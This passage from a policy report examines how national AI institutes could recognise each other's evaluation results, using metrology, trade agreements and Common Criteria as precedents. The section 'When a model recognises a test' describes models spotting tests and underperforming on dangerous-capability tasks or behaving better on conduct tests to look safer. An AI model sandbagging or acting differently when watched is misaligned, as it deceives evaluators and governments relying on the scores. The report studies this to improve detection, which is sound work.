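The figure for repeated runs assumes that the institute runs each task several times. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on the same 500 tasks. The agents' scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points between runs, and the standard deviation could exceed 1.5 points even at temperature zero. With 80 tasks, a standard deviation of 1.5 points would grow to about 3.8, and the institute would need to average six runs to bring it back to 1.5.

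Newer agents are no more consistent between runs. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), the standard deviation over three runs was between 0.6 and 3.9 points, though the agents' ranking barely changed. Total scores also hide much of the variation in individual tasks. *WatchPoint* (2026) compared two identical runs at temperature zero and found that 11.5% of 980 tasks changed between pass and fail. In *AgentLens* (2026), half of the 32 test cases passed in some of five runs and failed in others, yet the overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 points out of 100.

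The budget somewhat overstates the uncertainty from task sampling. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates the variation between questions from the variation between a model's answers to the same question. The formula behind the 5.6 points includes both, so adding a separate figure for repeated runs counts some of the run-to-run variation twice. If that variation was as large as in the coding study, task sampling alone would contribute about 4.1 points and the total would be 6.4, giving a result of 50 ± 13%, which still includes 60%. Wang also finds that when two models answer the same questions, variation between runs usually matters more than the choice of questions. Institutes comparing results on shared tasks would therefore gain more from extra runs than from extra tasks.

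An uncertainty of two percentage points for scoring is reasonable if institutes have checked the judge against expert verdicts. For example, a judge that wrongly passes 8% of failures and wrongly fails 4% of successes would turn a true 50% into 52%. Unchecked judges can introduce much larger errors. Vaghasiya and colleagues evaluated one setup 23 times on a benchmark with an AI judge, and the setup's score ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. In Messing's analysis of a safety benchmark, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, while the wording of the prompt accounted for less than 0.5%.

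There is less evidence on elicitation. The three institutes' reading scores from 2024 had a standard deviation of 4.7 points, mostly because of prompting, so 4 points is a plausible estimate of its effect. But the error is lopsided, since poor elicitation usually makes a model look weaker than it is. A symmetrical interval of ±15 points therefore understates the chance that the model can do better than 50%, which is what matters for a threshold.

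An allowance of one point for serving is realistic only if the engine is fixed and known. With an unknown engine, the differences Pape and colleagues measured would justify a larger figure. The budget is modest compared with Messing's results. Counting only task sampling makes the standard uncertainty 24% too small here, while the usual calculation made it 53% to 70% too small in Messing's two applications.

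### Accuracy on the test and accuracy beyond it

Whether task sampling belongs in the uncertainty budget depends on what the government wants to know. NIST AI 800-3 (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is a model's accuracy on the questions in the test, from generalised accuracy, which is its accuracy on all similar questions.

Benchmark accuracy treats the 80 tasks as the whole test rather than a sample, so its uncertainty excludes the 5.6 points. The result is then 50 ± 9.6%, which just excludes 60%. Generalised accuracy remains 50 ± 15%. The same data can therefore show that a model is below a threshold on this test without showing that it is below the threshold for hacking tasks in general. NIST similarly found that two models could differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. A government that recognises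 a foreign score needs to know which kind of accuracy the stated uncertainty applies to.

Keller and colleagues recommend estimating generalised accuracy with a generalised linear mixed model. In a simple version, each AI model has an ability and each question has a difficulty, and the difference between them sets the chance *p* of a correct answer:

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = ability − difficulty

When ability and difficulty are equal, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. It falls to 27% if the question is one unit harder and rises to 73% if the question is one unit easier. The method is "mixed" because it treats the AI models as the specific ones being studied, but the questions as random draws from a larger population. By estimating how widely difficulty varies, evaluators can work out how much the score might change with another set of questions.

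The method also separates differences in difficulty between questions from inconsistency in a model's answers to the same question. In a NIST example, the tested models averaged about 83% on two sets of questions, one about simple tables and one about whether arguments are logically valid. The table questions varied more in difficulty, while the models' answers to the same logic question were less consistent. An institute with money for 1,000 more answers should therefore favour new questions for the table test and repeated runs for the logic test.

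Mixed models often give narrower intervals than simple averages, but they depend on more assumptions. One is that the questions in the test resemble those outside it. This is plausible for school mathematics, but nobody has a list of all possible cyberattacks from which to draw 80 at random. If the test's developers chose tasks that were easy to grade automatically, the calculated uncertainty would not cover the attacks they left out.

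### When a model recognises a test

A gauge block stays the same length when it is measured, but an AI model might behave differently if it detects signs of a test, such as an artificial file name or an unusually tidy problem. It might try less hard on a test of dangerous skills or follow the rules more carefully on a test of its conduct, and either would make it look safer than it is.

Suppose a model can solve 60% of a set of tasks, but recognises 30% of them as tests and solves only 20% of those. Its score will be 48%. Every institute that runs these tasks will get about 48%, so their E_n scores will be close to zero and the comparison will look like a success. More runs will reduce the random error, but the score will still be about 12 percentage points too low. Sealing the tasks doesn't solve the problem, since a model can recognise a test it has never seen. Nor does scoring stored transcripts,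 because they record the altered behaviour.

When metrologists know the size of such a bias, they correct the result and add the uncertainty of the correction. AI institutes usually can't, because they don't know how often the model recognised a test or how much this changed its behaviour. According to the Network, how to measure awareness that a model doesn't put into words is an open line of research. Institutes can investigate by running the same tasks with and without the obvious signs of a test. If the score rises from 48% to 54% without them, those signs probably lowered it by about 6 points, but the model may have noticed others that the evaluators missed. The institute should therefore report this risk separately from the ±15 points, which describe only how the model behaves under test.

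## When authorities accept a foreign result and when they refuse

Institutes can give regulators good reasons to accept a foreign result, but a technical arrangement such as the CIPM MRA cannot oblige them to. Suppose the British and German institutes agreed on a hacking test for AI models, ran it well and reported nearly the same score. A regulator in Berlin would still have to decide whether to rely on the British result next time or pay for a German one. If the model later helped someone break into a bank, the regulator would have to answer for that decision, whoever had run the test.

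Technical trust counts for little without a legal basis. After Brexit, at the end of 2020, British certifiers lost the right to carry out the product approvals that EU law reserves for designated bodies. Their staff and methods had not changed, and UKAS, which accredited them, stayed in the European accreditation bodies' recognition agreement.

### What trade law requires

The general rule is in Article 6 of the part of the WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* that covers technical barriers to trade. Governments must accept the results of other members' conformity assessments "whenever possible", even if the foreign procedures differ from their own. This applies only if the importing government judges that those procedures give equivalent assurance. It can first ask for consultations about the foreign body's competence, and it can limit acceptance to bodies that the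 exporting government has designated.

Accreditation helps a foreign result gain acceptance, but governments only have to take it into account as an indication of competence. The title of ILAC's *The World Trade Organization’s Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade recognises the ILAC MRA* is therefore an overstatement. Article 6 of the agreement mentions accreditation as one example of how to show competence and doesn't name any arrangement. Accreditation bodies signed the ILAC MRA only in 2000, years after the WTO agreement.

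Governments can also depart from international guides on conformity assessment for national security reasons. They must explain the departure if asked, but they do not have to disclose information if they consider disclosure contrary to their essential security interests.

Two other limits probably matter more for AI. The rules concern products, so they may not apply to a model that a company offers as an online service. They also concern conformity with a regulation or standard. If no law limits how well a model may hack, a hacking score of 55% is not a finding of conformity, and Article 6 does not require any government to accept it.

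The duty is much firmer inside the European Union. Regulation 765/2008 gives each member state a single accreditation body and obliges national authorities to accept accreditation certificates from other member states' bodies that have passed peer evaluation. They must also accept reports from the laboratories those bodies accredit, so a French authority can't reject a Polish report just because it would prefer a French one. The member states share a market, a legislature and a court that can enforce this duty, while the AI institutes' Network has none of these.

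### The EU–US agreement of 1998

Governments outside such a union usually negotiate recognition one sector at a time. The EU and the United States did this for six sectors in their *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* (1998). Each side agreed to accept assessments by listed bodies on the other side, provided those bodies applied the importing side's requirements. For example, an American laboratory can assess a radio for sale in Europe, but it must apply European rules. The text states that the parties are not accepting each other's standards.

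The negotiators made it easier to remove a foreign assessment body than to add one. When one side proposes a new body, the other has 60 days to respond, and a documented objection to the body's competence keeps it off the list. If one side challenges a listed body and the joint committees can't settle the matter within about 20 days, the challenger can have the body suspended. Regulators can still take a dangerous product off the market immediately, but they must give the other side their reasons within 15 days. Being able to stop this quickly makes it less risky for a regulator to accept foreign results.

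The sectors fared very differently:

| Sector | What the importing authority had to accept | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Telecoms; electromagnetic compatibility | Tests and approvals against published limits | Came into regular use |
| Recreational craft | Assessments against boat safety rules | Came into use |
| Electrical safety | Laboratories' safety tests and certification | Never worked in practice |
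| Medicines | Reports on factory inspections | Stalled, then revived in 2017 |
| Medical devices | Reports on quality systems and some product evaluations | Stalled during the transition period |

The committee in charge was listing testing bodies for telecoms and electromagnetic compatibility by its third decision, according to USTR's *1998 U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement Joint Committee Decisions*. Electromagnetic compatibility means that a device does not disturb other electronics or suffer from their interference. Implementation was slower for medical devices. The FDA, the American regulator for medicines and medical devices, was still writing joint progress reports on it at the end of 2002, more than four years after the signing.

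The difference probably comes from what the authorities had to trust. A laboratory measures a radio's emissions by a published method, and a doubtful regulator can buy the same model and measure it again. The FDA's two annexes mostly cover inspection reports (Federal Register, 1998). An inspection depends on what the inspector noticed that day, and nobody can repeat it under the same conditions. The FDA therefore had to decide whether it could trust each EU country's inspectorate, and for medicines it finished only in 2019. In electrical safety, the American workplace regulator, OSHA, insisted on approving each foreign laboratory itself, so the agreement had little effect.

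Later negotiators seem to have learned from this. The American *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* with Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway covers only telecoms, electromagnetic compatibility and recreational craft.

Governments can go further when their rules already match. Under an agreement with the EU on ships' equipment, the United States accepts certificates that European bodies issue under European rules, without further assessment, for a list of products. It can do this because both sides base their rules on the same international maritime conventions. The European Commission (2003) assured the member states that the agreement would not compromise safety at sea. Governments can also accept foreign results in stages. The Asia-Pacific economies' telecoms arrangement of 1998 has two phases, so a country can start by accepting foreign test reports and decide later whether to accept foreign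 approvals. An AI regulator could similarly accept a foreign score without accepting the foreign institute's verdict on whether the model is safe enough.

TACD, a transatlantic coalition of consumer groups, opposed parts of this approach. Its *Briefing Paper on Mutual Recognition Agreements* (2001) objected to moving regulators' duties to private bodies in another country, where the public has less control over them. It also warned that recognition can tie countries' procedures together and make them harder to improve. The objection to private bodies is weaker for AI institutes, since they are public. But the concern about tied procedures is stronger, because AI evaluation methods change within months and an agreement that fixed them would soon be out of date.

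A new sector also needs its own negotiation. ECIPE's *Calling on the EU-US Trade and Technology Council* proposes another annex to the 1998 agreement to extend recognition to machinery and electrical equipment. None of the existing annexes covers AI.

### Common Criteria, the closest precedent for software

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products such as firewalls, smart cards and operating systems. The vendor writes a "security target", which states the threats the product should resist and the functions that counter them. A laboratory, usually a commercial one, checks these claims using a shared method. A national certification body, often part of the country's cybersecurity agency, supervises the laboratory and issues the certificate. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA), the other members accept that certificate.

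Many certificates also state an evaluation assurance level (EAL) from 1 to 7, which NIST's *Evaluation Assurance Level* defines as a point on a predefined scale. The level indicates how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product, not how secure it is. At EAL2, the evaluators test the product's functions and look for weaknesses that an attacker with basic skills could exploit. At EAL4, they also study the detailed design and source code and consider more capable attackers.

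Before Common Criteria members accept certificates from a new country, they check how its certification body works. Their 2020 document, *Conducting Shadow Certifications*, requires a team of at least two experts to prepare, visit the site and write a report. The team concentrates on how well the certification body oversees its laboratories. Peer evaluators similarly check accreditation bodies by watching their assessors at work.

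A country can also join Common Criteria without issuing certificates. Common Criteria's *News and Events* reports 36 members in August 2025, but only 18 could issue certificates in March 2023. All five countries that joined between December 2024 and August 2025 joined as consumers of other countries' certificates. AI institutes could use the same division, with a new institute receiving results from the start and supplying them once others had checked its work.

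### Why members lowered the limit in 2014

Members originally recognised each other's certificates up to EAL4, a limit still listed on an outdated NATO page. Common Criteria's *CCRA Vision Statement* (2012) records a different approach, which the CCRA's management committee agreed on in September 2012. All members supported "collaborative protection profiles", which set out the security requirements for one type of product, such as disk encryption software. Supporting documents describe how to test these requirements. Governments, vendors and laboratories write the profiles together, and the committee expected them to make evaluations more repeatable and comparable. Without a profile, members would recognise an evaluation only up to EAL2. Two countries objected to this limit.

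The revised arrangement of September 2014 nevertheless included the limit. *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, a page from Germany's cybersecurity agency, BSI, explains that members still recognise certificates from before the change. Vendors can still obtain certificates at higher levels, and countries may choose to trust them, but the arrangement no longer requires this.

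The committee presented the change as a way to get better results. *Programming the Evaluation Robot* (2012), by the testing company atsec, says more bluntly that some countries had apparently concluded that they could not trust others' certificates at the old levels. This is one laboratory's opinion, and "apparently" suggests that atsec was guessing at the governments' motives. But the explanation is plausible, because a deeper evaluation depends more on the evaluator's judgement about where to look, which makes two competent laboratories more likely to reach different results.

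A smaller group of countries can agree to recognise certificates at higher levels, as European countries later did in the 2010 version of their own agreement, SOG-IS. They recognised each other's certificates at the highest levels for smart cards and similar devices, for which their laboratories had developed detailed common methods.

Members can also refuse certificates for reasons of national security. Under the earlier SOG-IS agreement (1999), a country that is considering a product to protect classified information does not have to recognise the product's foreign certificate, but this exception applies "in respect of that application only". The CCRA has a similar exception. A government can therefore reject a foreign certificate for a firewall in its defence ministry and still accept the same certificate when the firewall is used in a hospital.

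The UK stopped issuing certificates in 2019 but still recognises those of other members. Its cybersecurity centre explained that evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant to security as a whole, and that few British developers and buyers wanted certificates. In the same year, the CCRA began archiving certificates once they were five years old. Both a product and the attacks on it can change a great deal in that time.

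### Tests of cyber and biological capability

An automated hacking benchmark with a fixed protocol and an agreed scorer is the AI evaluation most like a Common Criteria evaluation with a collaborative profile. If AI institutes follow the path of Common Criteria, they will recognise results from such benchmarks first. A three-week attempt by experts to get a model past its safeguards and obtain help with a biological weapon is more like an EAL4 evaluation without a profile. A government would learn more about the danger from it, but the result would depend heavily on who did the testing. Institutes could extend recognition to such work as they develop common methods, probably in small groups at first.

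The security exception would be harder to copy. Most firewalls never protect classified information, so the CCRA's exception leaves many certificates to recognise. But national security is the reason for testing whether a model can attack a power grid, so a broad exception could cover nearly every useful result. The CCRA's exception depends on how a country will use the product, and AI institutes could likewise tie theirs to how a government will use the result. A government might accept a foreign cyber evaluation when it advises banks on their defences, but insist on its own when it chooses a model for military planning.

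A regulator can also sensibly act on a foreign warning with weaker evidence than it would require for a foreign reassurance. If a foreign institute wrongly reports that a model can plan a serious attack, a regulator that believes the report loses some time and orders a second test. If the institute wrongly reports that the model can't, a mistake that poor elicitation makes more likely, the regulator may leave the public exposed.

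An all-clear would also expire much sooner than a Common Criteria certificate. Even if a model's weights never change, people may build better tools around it within months and get better performance from it than the institute did.

### What the AI laws provide

None of the main AI laws in Europe or the American states appears to require a regulator to accept a foreign institute's evaluation:

| Law or code | Role of outside evaluation | Weight of a foreign institute's result |
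|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Designated bodies assess some systems before sale | No automatic weight; Article 39 allows foreign assessors under an agreement |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The AI Office can test models or appoint experts | Possible evidence, with no special status |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories involve external evaluators | Possible evidence in the developer's report |
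| California, SB 53 | Developers describe their use of outside assessors | Apparently none |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers publish safety frameworks | Apparently none |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Independent auditors check large developers every year from 2028 | Apparently none |

Article 39 of the EU AI Act comes closest to recognition. It concerns "notified bodies", the organisations that assess certain high-risk systems before a company may sell them. A body from outside the EU can do this work if its country has an agreement with the EU and the body meets the Act's requirements or an equivalent level of compliance. This follows the 1998 approach, in which a foreign assessor applies the importer's rules. Article 39 would not help an institute that had tested a general-purpose model by its own methods, because notified bodies do not assess such models. Many high-risk systems do not need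 a notified body either, because the Act lets their developers carry out the assessment.

Under the EU AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them for systemic risks, and the EU's AI Office can run its own evaluations. The Office's staff could take a British report seriously, but the Act has no rule on how much weight to give it.

External evaluators can also contribute through the voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can use to show that they meet these duties. Signatories have to give these evaluators "appropriate" access to the model, information about it and time to test it. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that the code does not explain what this means in practice, and they propose three levels of access. At the lowest level, evaluators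 can only query the model and know little about it. At the middle level, they see some of its internal workings. At the highest, they have full access, including the ability to train it further.

Access affects recognition because an evaluator who can only send questions through a company's normal service may mistake a model's refusal to answer for an inability to answer. A regulator would have a sound reason to reject a foreign institute's all-clear based on such a test, however careful the institute had been.

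The American state laws focus on developers. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. The law also has a recognition clause, but it covers only federal rules on incident reporting. The state can designate federal rules that are at least as strict as its own, and developers can then follow those. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies mainly on published frameworks and incident reports. In Illinois, a foreign firm might be able to act as the independent auditor, but it would be auditing a developer under Illinois law. Its audit would not give legal effect to a test that a foreign government had run for its own purposes.

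For now, a foreign evaluation would therefore usually reach these state authorities through the developer, who has an incentive to present the most flattering result. The regulator should ask about the other reports if three institutes have tested a model and it has received only one.

### Secret tests and foreign trust

A regulator that can legally accept a foreign result still needs some way to judge whether the work was sound. The most important tests are often the hardest to inspect. In May 2026 the American institute, then called CAISI, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), the agreements support testing in classified settings, and developers may supply models with reduced safeguards or none. By then the institute had completed more than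 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Foreign governments would probably learn a lot from such results, but would have little chance of checking them.

In its 2026 post for ISED, the Canadian institute proposes giving different audiences different amounts of detail. The public would get enough to understand the result without learning how to misuse the model. Trusted governments and evaluation networks could receive more sensitive information under suitable controls. For example, members of the Network could receive successful jailbreak methods through secure channels. Developers could receive detailed findings to help them fix weaknesses. When evaluators can't release a dangerous dataset, they should explain how they built and validated it and perhaps provide synthetic examples. They should also disclose any relationship with the model's developer.

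This would give a foreign regulator much more information than a score alone. But synthetic examples can't reveal a wrong answer or a broken file in the real tasks, and the institutes found such faults in 2025 by reading transcripts of real tasks. Under the proposal, each evaluator also decides what to send and to whom, whereas a government that has to rely on a result would want to know beforehand what it is entitled to see.

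Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, offers a way to make those decisions. For each kind of information, an institute asks whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or increase security risks, and whether the information is a company's property. The answers produce three groups:

| Thurnherr's advice | Examples | What a foreign institute could do with it |
|---|---|---|
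| Share by default | Evaluation standards, testing software | Use the same methods |
| Decide case by case | Detailed test methods, results after a model's release | Check a finished result |
| Do not share by default with the Network | Results and model access before release, company secrets | Check or repeat a test before release |

The last column, which is not Thurnherr's, shows a problem for recognition. The information that institutes can share most easily helps them adopt common methods. But to check a particular result, another institute needs information from the other two groups, including the most sensitive kind if it wants to act before a model's release.

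Thurnherr is cautious mainly because companies may stop cooperating with an institute that passes on their secrets, at least where no law compels them to share. Leaks could also help criminals or rival states. Thurnherr is judging plausible risks rather than reporting actual leaks, and expects the categories to change as institutes gain legal powers. In the meantime, Thurnherr allows that pairs of trusted allies could share the most sensitive information, but also warns that too much sharing could create a research "monoculture" in which institutes stop checking important results independently.

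### Could confidential peer review replace disclosure?

Another possibility is for assessors from two or three foreign institutes to visit the host, read its secret tasks, inspect transcripts and repeat the scoring on its computers. They would take no material home, and other governments would receive only their conclusions.

Charnock and colleagues list safeguards that would suit such a visit, including on-site reading rooms, temporary accounts, records of every file opened and non-disclosure agreements. They argue that such measures, which other industries already use, can probably manage the risks of giving outside evaluators more access. Their argument concerns companies, though, and a state may be more reluctant to show foreign officials its tests of biological weapons knowledge. Assessors would still remember what they read in a reading room, and Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators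 who work for several companies could carry knowledge from one to another.

Reviewers could learn a lot from a small sample. If a fault affects 5% of an institute's transcripts, reviewers who read 50 at random have a 92% chance of seeing at least one example (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). If it affects only 1%, the chance falls to 39%, and they would need to read about 300 to have a 95% chance. At the pace of the experts Vaghasiya and colleagues employed, reading 300 would take about 54 hours, which a small team could manage in a week. The reviewers would also have to recognise the fault when they saw it, and they should choose the transcripts themselves.

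As with the peer evaluation of accreditation bodies, outsiders couldn't tell whether a favorable review reflected good work or a lenient reviewer. Countries whose experts can't get security clearance would always have to rely on the reviewers' judgment, and might reasonably ask for grounds to trust it.

How much this matters depends on what a government does with the result. If it wants to warn banks that a new model can find flaws in their software, the reviewers' assurance is probably enough, because a mistake would only cause the banks some unnecessary work. If it wants to keep a model off the market, the developer may go to court and demand to see the evidence. The regulator would be in a weak position if it could only reply that foreign experts had read the evidence and were satisfied. It would have to get permission to show the evidence to a judge in private, or repeat the decisive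 part of the test itself.

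## How an arrangement among AI institutes could work

No AI institute appears to have published a full plan for recognising other institutes' results, but researchers and governments have proposed parts of one. Depending on the proposal, one country would accept another's scores, the competence of its testers or its whole system of regulation.

### What existing proposals would have institutes recognise

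*Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief on how the British institute and the EU's AI Office could work together, comes closest to the metrology model. One option it lists is to "mutually recognise evaluation results". Another is to align how the two bodies set and measure risk thresholds, for "mutual risk measurement recognition". If the AI Office recognised British results, it would accept, for example, a finding that a model solved 55% of a set of hacking tasks. If it recognised British risk measurements, it would presumably also accept the estimate of how close that ability brings the model to causing serious harm. It could still set its own threshold, because Thurnherr and colleagues expect thresholds to reflect each side's priorities and tolerance for risk.

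The brief does not explain what evidence would justify either kind of recognition. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that the two bodies start with a memorandum of understanding and agree on who evaluates which systems. They would keep separate any tests that involve sensitive information or special access to a model, which would exclude much of the pre-release testing for severe risks from the arrangement. The AI Office is also a regulator, while companies give the British institute confidential information voluntarily. Companies might share less if a British result could lead to an EU fine.

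Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects companies to favour harmonised testing because they won't want to repeat evaluations that provide the same evidence. If the institutes agreed on the steps for a test and their governments adopted them, those steps would become a common standard. An international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency could later check compliance. Countries would then recognise each other's regulatory regimes. A country without a certified regime could not import the most advanced chips, a much harsher penalty than any in the CIPM MRA.

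Other proposals would have governments and companies recognise the evaluator. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes an accreditation programme for private auditors of AI companies, and an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators, so that developers no longer choose who tests them. Both proposals focus more on making evaluators independent of developers than on getting their results accepted abroad. Like laboratory accreditation, neither would establish that two competent evaluators get the same score.

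Calls for common testing are older and vaguer, and none of the following would oblige a government to accept a foreign score. In 2024, 27 governments and the EU agreed to develop interoperable safety testing regimes, according to Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk*. The research priorities in *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), which came from a conference with participants from 11 countries, include more repeatable measurements and protocols that different organisations can standardise. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that standardised evaluations would cut companies' costs even where countries regulate differently, and calls for qualified examiners. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European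 Commission want UN members to consider an international body to verify compliance.

Membership of an ILAC or IAF recognition arrangement is weak evidence that a country can cooperate across borders on AI, because an accreditation body can join based on its work with food laboratories. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index that sorts countries into tiers, nevertheless counts membership as a sign of this capacity.

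### A design built from existing parts

The following design is this report's own analysis, and no institute has adopted it. It borrows most from the CIPM MRA. Each institute would publish a separate claim, much like a CMC, for each type of test. An invented claim for institute A might look like this:

| Part of the claim | Institute A's entry |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Share of 80 sealed exploit-development tasks that a model solves under the common protocol |
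| Range | Scores from 10% to 90% |
| Access needed | The full model with safeguards off |
| Elicitation | 100 hours of staff time |
| Expanded uncertainty | 10 percentage points, for these tasks only |
| Known shortfall | 5 percentage points |
| Expiry | 12 months after the last comparison |

The range excludes very low and very high scores, where the test barely distinguishes between models. The claim doesn't cover biological hazards or finding new vulnerabilities.

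The institutes would check their claims each year in a blind comparison on two frozen reference models, one weak and one strong. In one part, all would use identical settings, so that only their systems and scoring could cause disagreement. If repeated runs, scoring and serving contribute the uncertainties estimated earlier, each institute's result has a standard uncertainty of √(1.5² + 2² + 1²), or 2.7 points. With six institutes, the reference value has a standard uncertainty of 2.7/√6, or 1.1 points. Suppose the reference value is 44% and institute A reports 41%. The deviation of 3 points has an expanded uncertainty of 2√(2.7² − 1.1²), or 4.9 points, so A's E_n score is 3/4.9, or 0.6, and A passes.

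In the other part, each institute would get the best score it could within 100 hours. Reviewers would read the transcripts behind the highest score, and if they confirmed that the successes were genuine, that score would become the reference. If the reference was 58% and A scored 53%, A would publish a shortfall of 5 percentage points.

To keep the comparison blind, each institute would publish a hash of its results file before anyone shared results. A hash is a short code that no longer matches if someone changes the file. The organiser could then take part without being able to change its own result unnoticed after seeing the others, which would fix a weakness of key comparisons in metrology.

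Assessors from two other institutes would review A's routine work on site, read transcripts from recent tests and look for broken tasks.

A public register would list every claim, each named institute's deviations, and the reviewers' conclusions. The register could cover sensitive tests too, since publishing a deviation of 3 points, for example, would reveal nothing about the tasks.

Claims would expire after 12 months, the period Singapore already uses for its accredited AI testers. Individual results may need to expire sooner. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state their assumptions and lapse automatically when one no longer holds. A model's hacking score could lapse when the developer updates the model or when much better tools for it appear.

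An institute that failed a comparison would have one chance to repeat it within a month, on a different reference model. Even if all six institutes had stated their uncertainties correctly, there would be about a 26% chance that at least one had an E_n score above 1. The chance that a particular institute would fail twice by luck is about 0.25%, so a second failure would automatically suspend the claim. The register would also flag the institute's results since its last successful comparison, so that governments could reconsider any decision that relied on them.

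### Following one result from institute A to institute B

Suppose institute A tests a new model before its release, and the model solves 38 of the 80 tasks, or 47.5%. Institute B advises a government that will consider restrictions if a model can solve 60% of them. B looks up A's claim in the register and finds that it is still valid and covers this test and scores of this size. A also had the access the claim requires. B can therefore accept that A followed the protocol and that the score is accurate to within about 10 points.

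B then corrects the score for A's usual shortfall, which raises it to 52.5%. Given the uncertainty, the model's true score could be as high as about 62%. Without the correction, the upper end would have been about 57%, and B would have told its government that the model was below the threshold.

B can investigate this by redoing only the elicitation, without repeating the whole test. It takes the 42 tasks the model failed and tries different prompts and tools. The model may solve some of them by luck on a new attempt, so B also reruns them with A's settings. If the model solves nine tasks with B's methods and three with A's, B can attribute six extra tasks to its own methods. The estimate rises to 44 out of 80, or 55%. B still cannot rule out 60%, but it now has evidence about this model instead of a correction that A derived from an older one. If the developer gives only A access, B could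 ask A to run B's prompts while B's staff watch.

B must also test whatever A's claim leaves out, such as whether the safeguards work for users who write in B's language.

However accurate the score is, B and its government have to judge for themselves how quickly the country's banks can fix their software, how many criminals could use the model, and whether 60% is a sensible threshold. A can contribute evidence, but it isn't accountable to the people who would bear the consequences.

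Recognition saves the most work when a result is far from the threshold. If A had reported 20%, the same calculation would have given an upper end of about 35%, and B could have accepted the result without running the model.

### Three lighter options

Institutes could cooperate without building all of this. They could share reports, divide tests among themselves or run one joint test.

| Option | Cost | Speed | What a government has to trust |
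|---|---|---|---|
| Share reports | Low | Days or weeks after a test | The institute's account of its own work |
| Divide tests | Lowest overall | As fast as one institute | Work that no other institute repeats |
| Run one joint test | High in staff time | Months | The institutes that ran the model |
| Recognise results | High at first, lower later | Days or weeks, once claims exist | Comparisons and reviews of each institute |

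Institutes can share reports quickly. The British institute published its evaluation of Claude Mythos within a week, according to the policy centre CEPA. But a report is useful to a foreign institute only if it explains the method. The White House announced its testing framework in August without disclosing the metrics (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Without them, a foreign institute could not judge a score from the tests, even if it trusted the Americans completely.

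Dividing tests among the institutes would save the most work. If ten institutes each ran six kinds of test on a new model, they would run 60 tests, but if they divided the work they would run only six. Belfield suggests that one institute might specialise in biological risks and another in understanding how models work internally. But governments would then depend on results that nobody else had checked. Having two institutes run each kind of test would provide a second result and still take 12 tests instead of 60.

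A joint test lets every participant see the method, but it may not show what each could do alone. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant have direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work.

Institutes could reasonably begin by sharing full reports, add a yearly comparison, and divide tests only in fields where the comparisons have gone well.

### Models change faster than metrologists compare

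Key comparisons take years. The silicon sphere comparison began in 2022 and its report appeared in 2025, while the thermometer report came about eight years after the last measurement. AI develops much faster. The British AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The institute had evaluated 16 models by March 2025, according to Thurnherr and colleagues, and more than 30 by the time of CEPA's 2026 article, so it has evaluated a new one every month or two.

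A comparison tests the institutes, so they would not need to hold one for every new model. Recognition would be unworkable if they did. A metrology institute doesn't organise a new comparison for each customer's thermometer, and an AI institute could likewise use one year's comparison to support its results on many models. AI comparisons can also be faster than those in metrology, because institutes can download the same file on the same day. The Network completed its three joint exercises in about eight months.

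The speed of progress still limits how long a claim can stay valid. An institute might test last year's models well but fail to get the best performance from a new kind of agent. If open models stay four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, a new reference model would start out that far behind and be 16 to 19 months behind after a year of use. Replacing it yearly therefore seems to be the minimum, and the institutes should run an extra comparison if new models need very different prompts or tools.

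### Few institutes have the skill or the access

CEPA reports that the British institute was the only non-American body with access to Mythos to judge its safety. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that this access is fragile because the institute has no legal power to demand models and relies on developers' goodwill. Depending on one or two institutes is therefore risky.

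Countries could join first as users of results, as they can under Common Criteria. Their first claims could then cover tests of open models, which need no developer's permission. Money isn't the only obstacle. Canada, a rich country, has no record of running a model in the joint exercises, and neither does Kenya. Adan and colleagues couldn't tell whether the two had chosen their roles. A comparison on an open model would let both countries show what they can do.

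The cost of joining would depend on the protocol. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has not settled whether cheaper versions of evaluations count as good practice. If a small institute can afford only half as many attempts per task, it could still take part by stating a larger uncertainty. It would also need access to unreleased models, and unless developers or governments provide that, the arrangement would cover mostly models that are already public.

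### A shared method can share a blind spot

Suppose any one test method has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous capability. If ten institutes use the same method, there is still a 20% chance that all of them will miss it. With two independent methods, the chance that both miss it falls to 4%. Real methods are never fully independent, so the benefit of using two would be smaller. Mutual recognition could remove that benefit entirely if it led every institute to adopt the same protocol.

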